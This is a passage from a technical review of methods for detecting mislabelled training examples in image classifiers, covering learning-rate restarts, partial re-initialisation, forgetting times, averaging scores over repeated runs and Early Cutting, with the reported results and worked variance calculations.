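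### Isolating the restart

A fair test would change only the learning-rate schedule, keeping the same network, noisy data, number of epochs and range of epochs over which losses are averaged. It would need at least three schedules: one that falls once, one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up, and a constant rate equal to the average of the cyclic one. The constant rate would show how much of the benefit comes from large steps in general. The test would also need several random seeds, because the differences could be small.

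Huang and colleagues' own comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the learning-rate cycles, but its constant-rate average leaves out the early epochs. Pickler and colleagues exclude specialised training procedures from their benchmark and represent O2U-Net by the mean loss over ordinary training, so their benchmark can't measure that effect.

A single training run without restarts can supply many useful loss readings, as long as the network has not yet memorised the wrong labels. *CTRL* (2022) records every example's loss in every epoch of such a run. On CIFAR-100, the average losses of clean and mislabelled examples stay clearly apart for most of training, but the losses of individual examples fluctuate a lot. To smooth them, the method caps each loss at twice the natural logarithm of the number of classes (9.2 for CIFAR-100) and averages over five epochs at a time. If the fluctuations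 in different epochs were independent, the averaging would reduce their typical size by a factor of 2.2.

Tanaka and colleagues had found that a high learning rate delays memorisation. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports the same from a comparison of constant rates of 0.1 and 0.001, and recommends cutting the rate once, abruptly, to 1% of its original value after the training loss has stabilised. The losses before that cut might be enough to detect mislabelled examples without restarts. The low-rate epochs of a restart cycle could still be useful if they let the network learn difficult clean pictures that it can't fit at a high rate, but it may memorise wrong labels in the same epochs.

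Two groups changed only the learning-rate schedule, but they measured test accuracy instead of detection of mislabelled examples. In *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a small set of trusted labels to weight each training example and to decide whether to replace its label with the network's own prediction. They compared warm restarts with a standard schedule, in which the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after 40,000 steps and again after 50,000. The first restart cycle lasts one epoch. Each later cycle is 1.5 times as long as the previous one and has a starting rate 0.9 times as high, so the tenth lasts about 38 epochs.

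With restarts, their method was 3% to 5% more accurate on the CIFAR datasets, especially when there was a lot of noise. They saw no strong benefit for ordinary training or for an older method that only reweights examples, and left the reason to future work. A restart may help mainly if the method then re-estimates its labels and weights, whereas an ordinary network would memorise the same wrong labels again.

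In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. An 18-layer network reached 77.5% accuracy with restarts and 77.9% with a single smooth fall in the learning rate. Without weight decay, the figures were 71.0% and 71.2%. Restarts alone therefore gave no benefit on well-labelled data, and the group did not repeat this comparison with label noise.

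Averaging may also discard some of the information that a restart provides. *Delving into Sample Loss Curve to Embrace Noisy and Imbalanced Data* (2022) feeds each example's whole loss curve into a second network, which outputs a weight for that example. It collects the curves under O2U-Net's cyclical learning rate, because different kinds of example have clearly different curves when the rate changes. Suppose one example's loss stays at 1.0, while another's jumps to 2.0 at each restart and then falls steadily to zero. Their means are equal, but a network that receives the full curves could still tell them apart.

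### Two networks with a cyclical rate

Zheng and colleagues trained two networks with a cyclical learning rate and had them select low-loss examples for each other, as in Co-teaching. The cycles served the same purpose as in O2U-Net. With 40% symmetric noise, test accuracy was 2.59 percentage points higher than O2U-Net's on CIFAR-10 and 6.11 points higher on CIFAR-100. On Clothing1M, the gain was 0.57 points.

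The second network could account for much of this. Without any restarts, Co-teaching had beaten the simple form of MentorNet on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 points at 20% symmetric noise and by 2.9 points at 50%. A second network alone might therefore produce roughly the 2.59-point gain at 40% noise, though the larger gain on CIFAR-100 may have other causes. O2U-Net also removes suspect examples once and then retrains, whereas the paired networks keep revising their selection. Separating these effects would require training a single network and a pair, each with and without cycles.

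Kamassury, Pickler and colleagues (2025), in *CCT* (Cyclic Co-Teaching), varied the keep rate in cycles as well as the learning rate, so the networks can reuse examples they dropped earlier. Both networks start from the weights of an ordinary pre-trained network. Each new cycle resumes from the best networks found so far, which limits the damage if a jump in the learning rate makes them worse. CCT outperformed several leading methods in most of the tests. But it changes the learning rate, the keep rate and the starting weights together, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

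### Repeated filtering when classes look alike

Small-loss selection is harder in fine-grained classification, where the classes are very similar, such as different models of car. Suppose a network gives the correct car model a probability of 0.40 and a similar model 0.35. The loss is 0.92 with the correct label and 1.05 with the similar model's label, a difference that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

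*CYFLOD* (Gilal, Al-Thelaya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with two additions to standard transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset trains further on another. The first filters out suspected wrong labels in repeated cycles instead of once. The second periodically damps the loss using SmoothStep, a function usually defined as 3x² − 2x³, which rises gently from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends.

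CYFLOD was tested on pictures of cars and aircraft, on CIFAR-10 and on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with real labelling mistakes. The reported results improved markedly under both symmetric and asymmetric noise. However, CYFLOD's cycles apply to the filtering and the loss, so these results are stronger evidence for repeated filtering than for learning-rate restarts.

### Resetting part of what the network has learned

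A learning-rate restart keeps all the weights, and a new initialisation keeps none. Zaidi and colleagues studied methods in between, training more than 15,000 networks in total. Their main method, Shrink & Perturb, divides training into stages and changes every weight between stages:

new weight = 0.4 × old weight + 0.1 × fresh random weight

The two-class model shows how this could help. If the model has memorised every example and gives each label a probability of 0.99, shrinking all weights to 0.4 of their size lowers that probability to 0.86 and raises the strength of each example's push on the weights from 0.01 to 0.14. The next steps can then separate the losses of clean and mislabelled examples, much as at the start of training. Deep networks behave less simply because many of their layers rescale their own outputs.

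Layer-wise re-initialisation, the other method they tested, keeps the early layers and gives the later ones new random weights. Either method can also include distillation, which trains the network partly to match its own predictions from the end of the previous stage. The next table gives test accuracy for an 18-layer network trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, with carefully tuned weight decay and learning rate.

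| Dataset and share of labels randomised | Ordinary training | Layer-wise | Shrink & Perturb | Shrink & Perturb with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.5% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 0% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
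| CIFAR-100, 40% | 58.6% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 66.6% |

Re-initialisation didn't help with the original labels, but it helped considerably with label noise. The gain was even larger on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where Shrink & Perturb raised accuracy from 29.3% to 42.2% with 40% of the labels randomised. Re-initialisation did help on well-labelled data when the researchers left out the other measures against overfitting, raising CIFAR-100 accuracy from 55.5% to 63.1%.

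Zaidi and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps. They also checked whether ordinary training did worse than training with resets under label noise only because it went on too long, but a shorter run still did worse. They suspect that the resets keep the network from confidently fitting wrong labels.

However, these experiments don't separate the effect of re-initialisation from that of learning-rate restarts. The learning rate fell smoothly within each stage and started high again in the next, so every reset of the weights came with a restart. On well-labelled data, restarts alone did not reproduce the benefit, but the group did not run that control with label noise, so some of the gain in the table could come from the schedule. The group also measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether wrong labels are easier to detect from the losses after a reset.

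### Gradient ascent on suspect examples

Han, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Pumpout*, tried to remove memorised labels more directly. They later renamed the method SIGUA. In one version, each mini-batch is divided by loss, as in small-loss selection. The low-loss examples lower their own loss in the usual way, but the update raises the loss on the others:

gradient used = (sum over low-loss examples − γ × sum over suspects) / batch size

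The experimenter chooses γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, the method is ordinary small-loss selection. When γ is above 0, with batches of 128 and a keep rate of 80%, each update moves the network towards the labels of about 102 examples and away from the labels of the other 26.

Han, Niu and colleagues compare this to adding up 100 numbers and then learning that ten don't belong in the sum. Subtracting the ten is quicker than starting again. The comparison is imperfect because a gradient depends on the network's weights at the time, so subtracting the current gradient doesn't exactly cancel an update from twenty epochs ago.

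Gradient ascent is also weakest on wrong labels that the network has already memorised, where it would be most useful. As in the two-class model, an example pushes the network only weakly once the network fits it. If the network gives a memorised wrong label a probability of 0.9, the strength of the push is only 0.1, compared with 0.99 for a label that the network rejects and gives a probability of 0.01. A memorised wrong label also has a low loss, so the selection step would treat it as clean and strengthen it. The method is therefore better suited to stopping memorisation early than to reversing it afterwards.

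Ascent can also move the network further from the right answer on a difficult but correctly labelled picture, because that picture has a high loss too. The picture then looks even more suspicious. This may be one reason for keeping γ small. Han, Niu and colleagues found that values between 0 and 1 usually worked best, and that full-strength ascent interfered with training. They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of news texts. It improved both a form of MentorNet and a method that corrects the loss for known rates of confusion between classes, often significantly.

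### Second-split forgetting

After a restart, the network keeps seeing the wrong labels and can memorise them again. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, took those labels away. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the training set at random into two equal halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it fits every label.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half only, and check after every epoch which labels from the first half it still predicts.

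An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never predicts its given label again. A short forgetting time suggests that the label is wrong. Scoring the whole dataset requires repeating the procedure with the halves swapped.

Maini and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for both halves, with a peak of 0.1 in the tenth epoch, so the learning rate rises again in the second phase. If the rate in that phase is very small, a large network can learn the second half without forgetting the first, while a very large rate may make training diverge and the network forget almost everything. The results were fairly stable at rates like those in the first phase.

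The two-class model helps explain why the network forgets wrong labels first. The second half contains many correctly labelled dogs, and each pushes the network towards calling dogs "dog". This also affects the network's prediction for the old picture of a dog labelled "cat", which no longer pushes it towards "cat". A correctly labelled dog of a rare kind may have so little in common with the other pictures that training on them hardly affects the prediction for it.

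Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with far more dimensions than examples. They assumed that the second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples. At a suitable stopping point, the model has forgotten a mislabelled example but still predicts a rare one correctly. If training continues indefinitely, it forgets the rare one too. The model still correctly predicts a "complex" example, whose class has a weaker signal but enough examples in both halves.

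Their experiments tested the two kinds of difficult clean example separately. For the complex kind, they mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and mislabelled 10% of each. The network learned many clean photographs as slowly as it learned wrong labels, but in the second phase it forgot the wrong labels much sooner. For rare examples, they merged the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broad ones, each containing subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 pictures. The network took longer to learn pictures from small subgroups, but subgroup size had little to do with how soon it forgot a picture.

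| Kind of example | When the network learns it | When the network forgets it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, clean | Early | Usually never |
| Complex, clean | Late | Usually never |
| Rare, clean | Late | Slowly |
| Mislabelled | Late | Quickly |

This separation is useful because a high loss early in training doesn't reliably distinguish a rare picture from a mislabelled one. On CIFAR-10 with added label noise, removing the examples the network forgot first improved test accuracy, while removing those it learned last did little better than removing examples at random. Even without added noise, removing quickly forgotten examples did less harm than random removal.

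Maini and colleagues compared noise scores by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example gets a higher noise score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results with 10% of the labels changed to random wrong classes. "Learning time" is the epoch from which the network always predicts an example's label, and "correctness" is the share of epochs in which it predicts that label. The last column combines the rankings by learning time and forgetting time.

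| Dataset | Learning time | Correctness | Mean confidence | Forgetting time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |

Mean confidence did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and correctness did better on CIFAR-100, although Maini and colleagues write that forgetting time beats the alternatives on every dataset. Both measures came from the first phase alone and needed almost no extra computation. The combined score was at least as good as any single one, so forgetting seems to add information. The number of forgetting events during the first phase did badly, with an AUC of 0.580 on CIFAR-10 and 0.300 on CIFAR-100, probably because the network often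 learned the wrong labels so late that it had little time to forget them.

Forgetting time also correlated more strongly between seeds (0.81) than learning time did (0.52). The group lists ten sentences from film reviews that the language model BERT quickly forgot in a test, and all ten had wrong labels. For example, "Lacks depth" was labelled as positive.

The network can also forget correct labels quickly. When Maini and colleagues trained one to distinguish horses from airplanes, the first examples it forgot included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. It had apparently learned to rely on the background, and training on the second half of the data strengthened that reliance. Deleting these pictures as mislabelled would remove examples that could correct it.

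Systematic labelling mistakes could cause the opposite problem. If most blurred dogs in both halves are labelled "cat", training on the second half reinforces the mistake instead of making the network forget it. The group's experiments with added noise used random wrong labels, so they don't test this case. A second half with trusted labels, if available, would avoid the problem.

### Favouring clean examples without restarts

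Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes each training step instead of the schedule. It moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) studied a version that does this separately for every example. On CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, its best test accuracy was 17% higher than ordinary training's, because the network fitted more of the clean examples before it began to fit the wrong labels.

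In a linear model, the temporary move lowers the score of each example's label by a constant amount. If that amount is 1, the strength of the push rises from 0.10 to 0.23 for a clean example whose label has a probability of 0.9, but only from 0.90 to 0.96 for a mislabelled example whose label has a probability of 0.1. Clean examples therefore keep more of their influence after the model has learned them.

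Baek and colleagues found that in deep networks this reweighting explains little of the benefit, most of which comes from how the temporary move changes the network's Jacobian. In a simplified two-layer network, the effect resembles a penalty on large outputs from the hidden layer and large weights in the last layer. This penalty keeps the network from becoming too confident about clean examples, so they continue to influence training. The method delays memorisation but does not prevent it. Test accuracy still peaks partway through training and then falls, so the gain depends on stopping early.

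## 2019–2026: Averaging over repeated initialisations

O2U-Net and similar methods take all their loss readings from one network. Another way to get more readings is to train from several random initialisations and average each example's noise score over the runs, which removes much of the random variation in a single run's scores.

### The same example in different runs

Initial weights and data order affect when a network learns an example. One run might classify a photograph of a dog in an odd pose correctly from epoch 3, and another only from epoch 12. The photograph's average loss would then be much higher in the second run, even though its label is the same. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, while later changes matter much less. They compared whole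 networks rather than losses on single examples.

In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) compared single examples across runs. They fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and on photographs of birds, using ten seeds and the same training images each time. They ranked the examples by the epoch in which the network first classified them correctly. The rank correlation between two runs of the same network, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.41 and 0.72. Ranking the examples by number of forgetting events gave correlations between 0.37 and 0.56. A single run therefore gives real but imprecise information about an example.

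In an earlier analysis, Daga and Ramu had found almost no correlation and concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. This result came from a programming error that matched examples by their position in the training set, although each seed had produced a different training set in a different order. Anyone who averages scores over runs has to match the examples by identity, and matching them incorrectly produces no error message.

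### How averaging reduces the error

An example's score in one run can be written as

score = long-run mean + error of this run

The long-run mean is the average score over an unlimited number of runs with the same network design, data and settings. Let s be the standard deviation of the error, and c the correlation between the errors of two readings. The variance of the sum of m readings is m × s², plus c × s² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different readings. Dividing by m² gives

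variance of the average = s² × (1 + (m − 1)c)/m

Suppose s is 0.5 and there are ten readings. If their errors are independent, c is 0 and the standard deviation of the average is 0.5 × √(1/10), or 0.16. If c is 0.6, it is 0.5 × √(6.4/10), or 0.40. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of readings would only reduce it to 0.39.

The difference affects detection. Suppose the long-run mean is 0.5 for every clean example and 1.5 for every mislabelled one, the errors follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 1.0.

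| Readings | Standard deviation of the average | Examples on the wrong side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 16% |
| Ten, correlation 0.6 | 0.40 | 11% |
| Ten, independent | 0.16 | 0.08% |

The formula can be checked against real runs. If errors from different seeds are independent and two single runs have a correlation of r, then two averages of m runs each should have a correlation of

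m × r/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events with ten seeds and found an average correlation of 0.892 between two seeds. From this, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.976 for five runs, which matches what they measured when they split the ten seeds into two groups of five.

### Ten runs or ten readings of one run

Runs from different seeds are randomised independently, so their errors should be independent. Ten epochs or ten cycles of one run build on the same weights, so their errors are likely to be correlated. For example, if the network happened to learn the oddly posed dog late, the loss on that picture is probably too high in many of the early epochs.

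*Deep Ensembles* (2019) supports this indirectly. Networks trained from different random weights made different predictions, while variants sampled around a single trained network made similar ones, even when their weights were fairly far from the original. But the variants came from techniques such as dropout and weight averaging, and a jump in the learning rate could change a network more.

O2U-Net averages over cycles of one network, not over fresh initialisations. Huang and colleagues write that repeated cycles reduce the statistical bias of the losses, but they don't report how strongly the errors in different cycles are correlated, so the 0.6 in the example is invented. Measuring the real correlation would require several cyclical runs with different seeds, to compare how much a training example's score varies between cycles of the same run with how much it varies between runs.

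Runs and readings can also be combined. Suppose the error has one part with variance a, which all readings from the same run share, and another with variance b, which is new for each reading. With m runs and k readings from each,

variance of the average = a/m + b/(m × k)

More readings per run reduce only the second term. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, a is 0.15 and b is 0.10.

| Runs | Readings per run | Standard deviation of the average |
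|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 |

Averaging over epochs still makes the timing matter less, so one can average over each run's epochs and then over the runs.

### Forty runs on CIFAR-10

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024), Kwok, Anand and colleagues measured how much scores vary. They trained a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) 40 times on CIFAR-10, for 160 epochs each time, and computed several scores for every training example. These included mean loss, mean accuracy, a probability-based version of the area under the margin, and the number of forgetting events.

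Most scores varied more from run to run for difficult examples than for easy ones. Mislabelled examples usually have high losses, so a detector mainly uses the part of the ranking where single runs are least precise. The scores of difficult examples were also further apart from one another, which partly compensates for this imprecision. The scores of easy examples varied little between runs but were so close together that small errors could still change their order.

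Kwok and colleagues then compared pairs of rankings, each based on scores averaged over five runs. Depending on the score, the median example moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset between the two rankings, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. If the rankings were unrelated, the median would be about 29%. Some examples moved much further, with the upper end of the 95% interval at 10% to 40% of the dataset.

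They also split the dataset into an easier and a harder half. Between two five-run averages, 5% to 20% of the examples switched halves, compared with 50% for two random splits. On CIFAR-10, 5% to 20% is 2,500 to 10,000 images.

Computing more scores from the same runs did not replace the need for more runs. In a principal component analysis, a single combination of the scores explained about 85% of the variation between them. All the scores contributed to it about equally, so they largely measure the same thing. When Kwok and colleagues ranked the examples by this combination, the ranking varied between sets of runs about as much as rankings by the individual scores did. Related scores, such as mean loss and mean accuracy, also tended to be wrong in the same direction in a given run.

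The dataset had no added label noise, so these figures measure how stable the ranking is when most labels are correct, not how many wrong labels a five-run average would miss. With 10% of the labels wrong, a detector would also cut the ranking near the top rather than in the middle. If the mislabelled examples there were far enough from the rest, even large changes in rank would make little difference to precision.

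### Ten short runs

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, averaged scores over ten runs to decide which training examples a network could do without. Their main score, EL2N, compares the predicted probabilities with the label, which has the value 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others:

EL2N = average over runs of √(sum over classes of (probability − label value)²)

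If a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "cat" and 0.01 for "fish", the result for that run is 0.13 with the label "dog" and 1.34 with the label "fish". The result can't exceed √2 (about 1.41), so a single run with an extreme prediction can't dominate the average as it can with mean loss.

Paul and colleagues computed the scores after 20 of the usual 200 epochs, then trained new networks on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest scores. These networks were about as accurate as those trained on all the data. Averaging scores over 10 to 20 runs worked better than using a single run, and further runs added little. This fits the formula, since with independent errors the standard deviation falls from 0.50 with one run to 0.16 with ten, but only to 0.11 with twenty.

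They also tested how wrong labels affect the choice of examples. They ranked CIFAR-10 by EL2N after ten epochs and trained on different stretches of the ranking, each containing 40% of the dataset. With the original labels, the best stretch left out roughly the 500 highest-scoring examples. After they shuffled the labels of a random 10% of examples, the best stretch left out more of the top-scoring examples. Wrong labels therefore seem to collect at the top of the averaged ranking, but Paul and colleagues didn't report what share of the top examples was mislabelled.

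Two smaller studies looked at detection directly, ranking examples by self-influence, an estimate of how much training on an example changes the network's output for it. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because few other examples support their labels. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) used 150 MNIST digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images, and gave 10% of the examples in each set their most plausible wrong label. The share of wrong labels found near the top of the ranking differed widely among 50 sampled networks, so the result from a single network could be good or bad by luck. The paper compares the single networks with the mean over all 50, but recommends no fixed number of runs in this test. Only 15 of the digits had wrong labels, so each one missed lowers the share found by almost seven percentage points.

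*f-INE* (2025) presents a score designed to account for randomness in training. On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, the share of wrong labels found rose more smoothly as more examples were flagged, which the paper attributes to less variable scores. But the method was only 0.05% better than the existing TracIn method. Reducing random error may help little when the wrong labels are already easy to find.

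### Thousands of runs to measure memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used repeated runs to measure how far networks memorise individual labels. They define memorisation as a difference between two probabilities, taken over the random choices in training:

memorisation = P(network predicts the label, if trained with the example) − P(network predicts the label, if trained without it)

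If a picture of a dog is mislabelled "cat", and networks predict "cat" in 98% of the training runs that include the picture and 3% of those that don't, the picture's memorisation is the difference, 0.95. For a typical, correctly labelled dog, networks predict "dog" in nearly all runs of either kind, so memorisation is close to 0.

Estimating this directly requires a separate set of runs for each example. A standard deviation of 0.1 requires about 1/0.1², or 100, runs without the example, which comes to 5 million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every run gives information about every example. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 include a given example and 1,200 don't, so the standard deviation of its estimate is at most about 0.017.

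The second probability is useful for detection because a network can't memorise a label it has never seen. However, Feldman and Zhang found both mislabelled and merely unusual pictures among the examples with high memorisation values, so a high value doesn't prove that a label is wrong. About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples, so many of them must have been useful.

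Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed much less computation. They trained one network on the full dataset, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This completely failed to detect memorised examples. The other layers had already been trained on every label, including those left out of the subset, and Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation takes place in these layers. Repeated runs are therefore much less informative if they all reuse weights that have already memorised the labels. Learning-rate restarts could have the same problem, although training after a restart changes all the layers.

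### Scoring the same model again

Some of the disagreement between runs may come from how the examples are scored rather than from training. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, separated the two for language models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the update makes correct answers more likely. Researchers often call a problem hard if the model solves it in only a small share of attempts, at most 10% in this study. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same problem can count as hard in one set of attempts and not in another, even if the model hasn't changed.

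Chakma and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 problems with five seeds. They measured the overlap between two sets of hard problems as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 32 answers per problem, the overlap between models from different seeds averaged 0.751. Scoring one saved model twice, with new answers each time, gave an overlap of only 0.798. Rescoring the same model therefore produced a disagreement (1 minus the overlap) of 0.202, about 81% of the apparent disagreement of 0.249 between seeds. With 128 answers per problem, the share was about 74%, although that figure rests on a single pair of seeds.

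More answers from the same model made the set of hard problems more stable. They estimate that two scorings with eight answers per problem would overlap by 0.63. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 answers per problem, and reaching 0.90 would take about 242, which is beyond the range they measured.

The overlap also depended on how the answers were combined. It was 0.877 when all 128 answers were used for one decision, and 0.791 when they were split into four groups of 32 and a problem counted as hard only if all four groups classified it as hard. For example, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time is well below the threshold. One group of 32 answers classifies it as hard with a probability of about 93%, but the probability that all four groups do so is only 74%. With all 128 answers together, it is about 99%. For noise scores, this suggests averaging over runs first and applying the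 threshold once, instead of flagging examples in each run and keeping those that every run flagged.

More readings of one model are the better use of computing time when readings vary a lot, runs vary little, and training is expensive. If a run costs T and a reading costs R, the variance for a given budget is lowest with

readings per run = √((b × T)/(a × R))

If b is four times a and a run takes as much compute as 100 readings, the best number of readings per run is 20. More readings are also better if the question is about one particular model, because differences between runs are then not an error.

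Image classifiers are usually different. With fixed weights and an unaltered image, a classifier without random components gives the same loss every time, so a second reading adds no new information. Readings differ only if something changes between them, for example if the image is cropped at random or the network is trained further. The 81% therefore can't be applied to the training losses of image networks, where new information has to come from more epochs or more runs.

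### Errors that every run makes

Averaging brings a score closer to its long-run mean, but that mean may be misleading. Suppose a correctly labelled but unusual picture has a long-run mean of 1.5, the threshold is 1.0 and the standard deviation is again 0.5. A single run wrongly flags the picture 84% of the time, and an average of ten independent runs wrongly flags it 99.9% of the time. Likewise, if every network learns a wrong label early, the label will look clean however many runs are averaged.

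Network design is one source of such shared errors. Kwok and colleagues compared ResNets with VGG networks, an older convolutional design, and varied the width and depth of both. Many examples were consistently harder for one design than for another, a difference that averaging over more seeds of one design can't remove. For most scores, the values for eight selected images were enough to tell a ResNet-20 from a 16-layer VGG network without a mistake.

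Daga and Ramu found the same when they ranked examples by how quickly the network forgot them. On the retinal scans, the rank correlation between two runs of the same design was 0.45 for ResNet-18 and 0.59 for DeiT-Small, but the correlation between the two designs was only 0.30. If run errors are independent, dividing 0.30 by √(0.45 × 0.59) gives an estimate of about 0.6 for the correlation between the designs' long-run means. Even with unlimited runs, the two designs would still give considerably different rankings of which examples are fragile. Averaging over several designs should reduce errors specific to one of them, but not errors common to all of them.

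Paul and colleagues, in contrast, found that EL2N scores from one network design worked just as well for choosing training data for another. The results are compatible, because finding individual wrong labels requires a much more precise ranking than leaving out the easiest part of a dataset.

A score can be stable and still contain no information about the labels. The first version of Paul and colleagues' paper reported that the size of each example's gradient, averaged over ten untrained networks, could identify important examples. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and traced it to a software bug that loaded the latest saved network, which had already been trained, instead of the network at step 0. Paul and colleagues then corrected their paper. Kirsch found that in truly untrained networks the score mostly reflects how large an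 image's pixel values are, and that choosing examples by it was no better than choosing at random. Averaging over more untrained networks would only measure the pixel values more precisely.

### The cost in training runs

If errors are independent, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs. The table compares how much compute several approaches need on datasets of 50,000 images.

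| Approach | Training needed for the scores |
|---|---|
| Mean loss over one ordinary run | 1 run |
| O2U-Net | Pre-training, then up to 200 epochs of cycles |
| EL2N, Paul and colleagues | 10 runs of 20 epochs, or 200 epochs in total |
| Stability study, Kwok and colleagues | 40 runs of 160 epochs, or 6,400 epochs in total |
| Memorisation on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang | 4,000 runs, each on 70% of the data |
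| Memorisation, leaving out one example at a time | About 5 million runs |

Repeated initialisation is practical if the runs are short. Ten runs of 20 epochs take as many epochs as one ordinary run of 200, and they can be done on ten machines at once, whereas the cycles of one network must run in sequence. Some of the runs may need no extra training, because people often try out several settings before training a final network. Paul and colleagues found that scores averaged over nine such trial runs, with different learning rates and weight decays, worked as well as scores from nine runs with the best settings. For very large models, however, even a second run may take too much compute.

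Clean examples that the networks have not yet learned get high scores in every short run, so averaging doesn't lower their scores. Early stopping has the same disadvantage. O2U-Net's cycles give a network more time to learn these examples, but its errors may be correlated across cycles. A fair comparison would set ten runs of 20 epochs against 200 epochs of cycles on the same noisy dataset, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Paul and colleagues made it.

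## 2020–2025: Wrong labels that are learned early and correct labels that are learned late

Restarts, forgetting times and repeated runs all give better measurements of how hard a label is for a network to fit. But some wrong labels are easy to fit because the picture looks like the class somebody mistook it for, and some correct labels are hard to fit because the picture is unusual.

### Wrong labels that suit the picture

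Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, tested whether wrong labels do more harm if a network learns them early. They gave 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, using instance-dependent noise. They trained a network on all the data and recorded when it learned each label, defined as the first time it predicted that label in two consecutive epochs.

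They sorted the 20,000 mislabelled examples by learning time, split them into five groups of 4,000, and added each group separately to the 30,000 clean examples. The five datasets therefore had the same clean examples and the same noise rate, about 12%. Networks trained from scratch on each dataset did worst with the earliest-learned wrong labels. The result on CIFAR-100 was similar.

Small-loss selection tends to keep examples whose wrong labels are learned early, which Yuan and colleagues call "mislabeled easy examples". They estimated how much each training example raises or lowers the loss on clean validation images, with a positive score meaning harm. The average score was 4.96 for the 4,000 wrong labels learned first, 3.01 for the 4,000 wrong labels learned last, and −2.22 for the 4,000 clean examples learned first.

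When the researchers trained a network on the 30,000 clean examples and then continued training it on each of the five datasets, it again learned the earliest group fastest, so the early learning was not just an accident of the first run.

To find out why, they looked at the network's last hidden layer, where pictures the network treats as similar lie close together. In a run with 20% instance-dependent noise, they measured how far each mislabelled example was from the centre of its true class and from the centre of its given class. Of the examples whose wrong labels were learned early, 53.8% were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled examples. This doesn't prove that the examples resembled the wrong class before the network learned their labels, because a network that has learned to label a picture "ship" will tend to place it among the ships.

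However, their examples make the explanation plausible. One is an image of an airplane against a large area of sea, labelled "ship". Early in training, a network may recognise ships mainly by the water around them, so training on the many correctly labelled ships also lowers the loss on this image. In the two-class model, this corresponds to an example whose random part z points strongly towards the wrong class. Its loss falls from the first step, as it does for most clean examples.

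### Early Cutting

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Early Cutting, uses a later state of the network to check the labels it learned early. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a network on the current data and select the examples it learned earliest.
2. Take the network from the epoch at which it begins to overfit. Among the earliest-learned two-thirds of the selected examples, find those that meet all three criteria: the loss is in the top 10%, the network's confidence in its own prediction is in the top 20%, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is in the bottom 20%.
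3. Remove those examples and use the rest for the next round.

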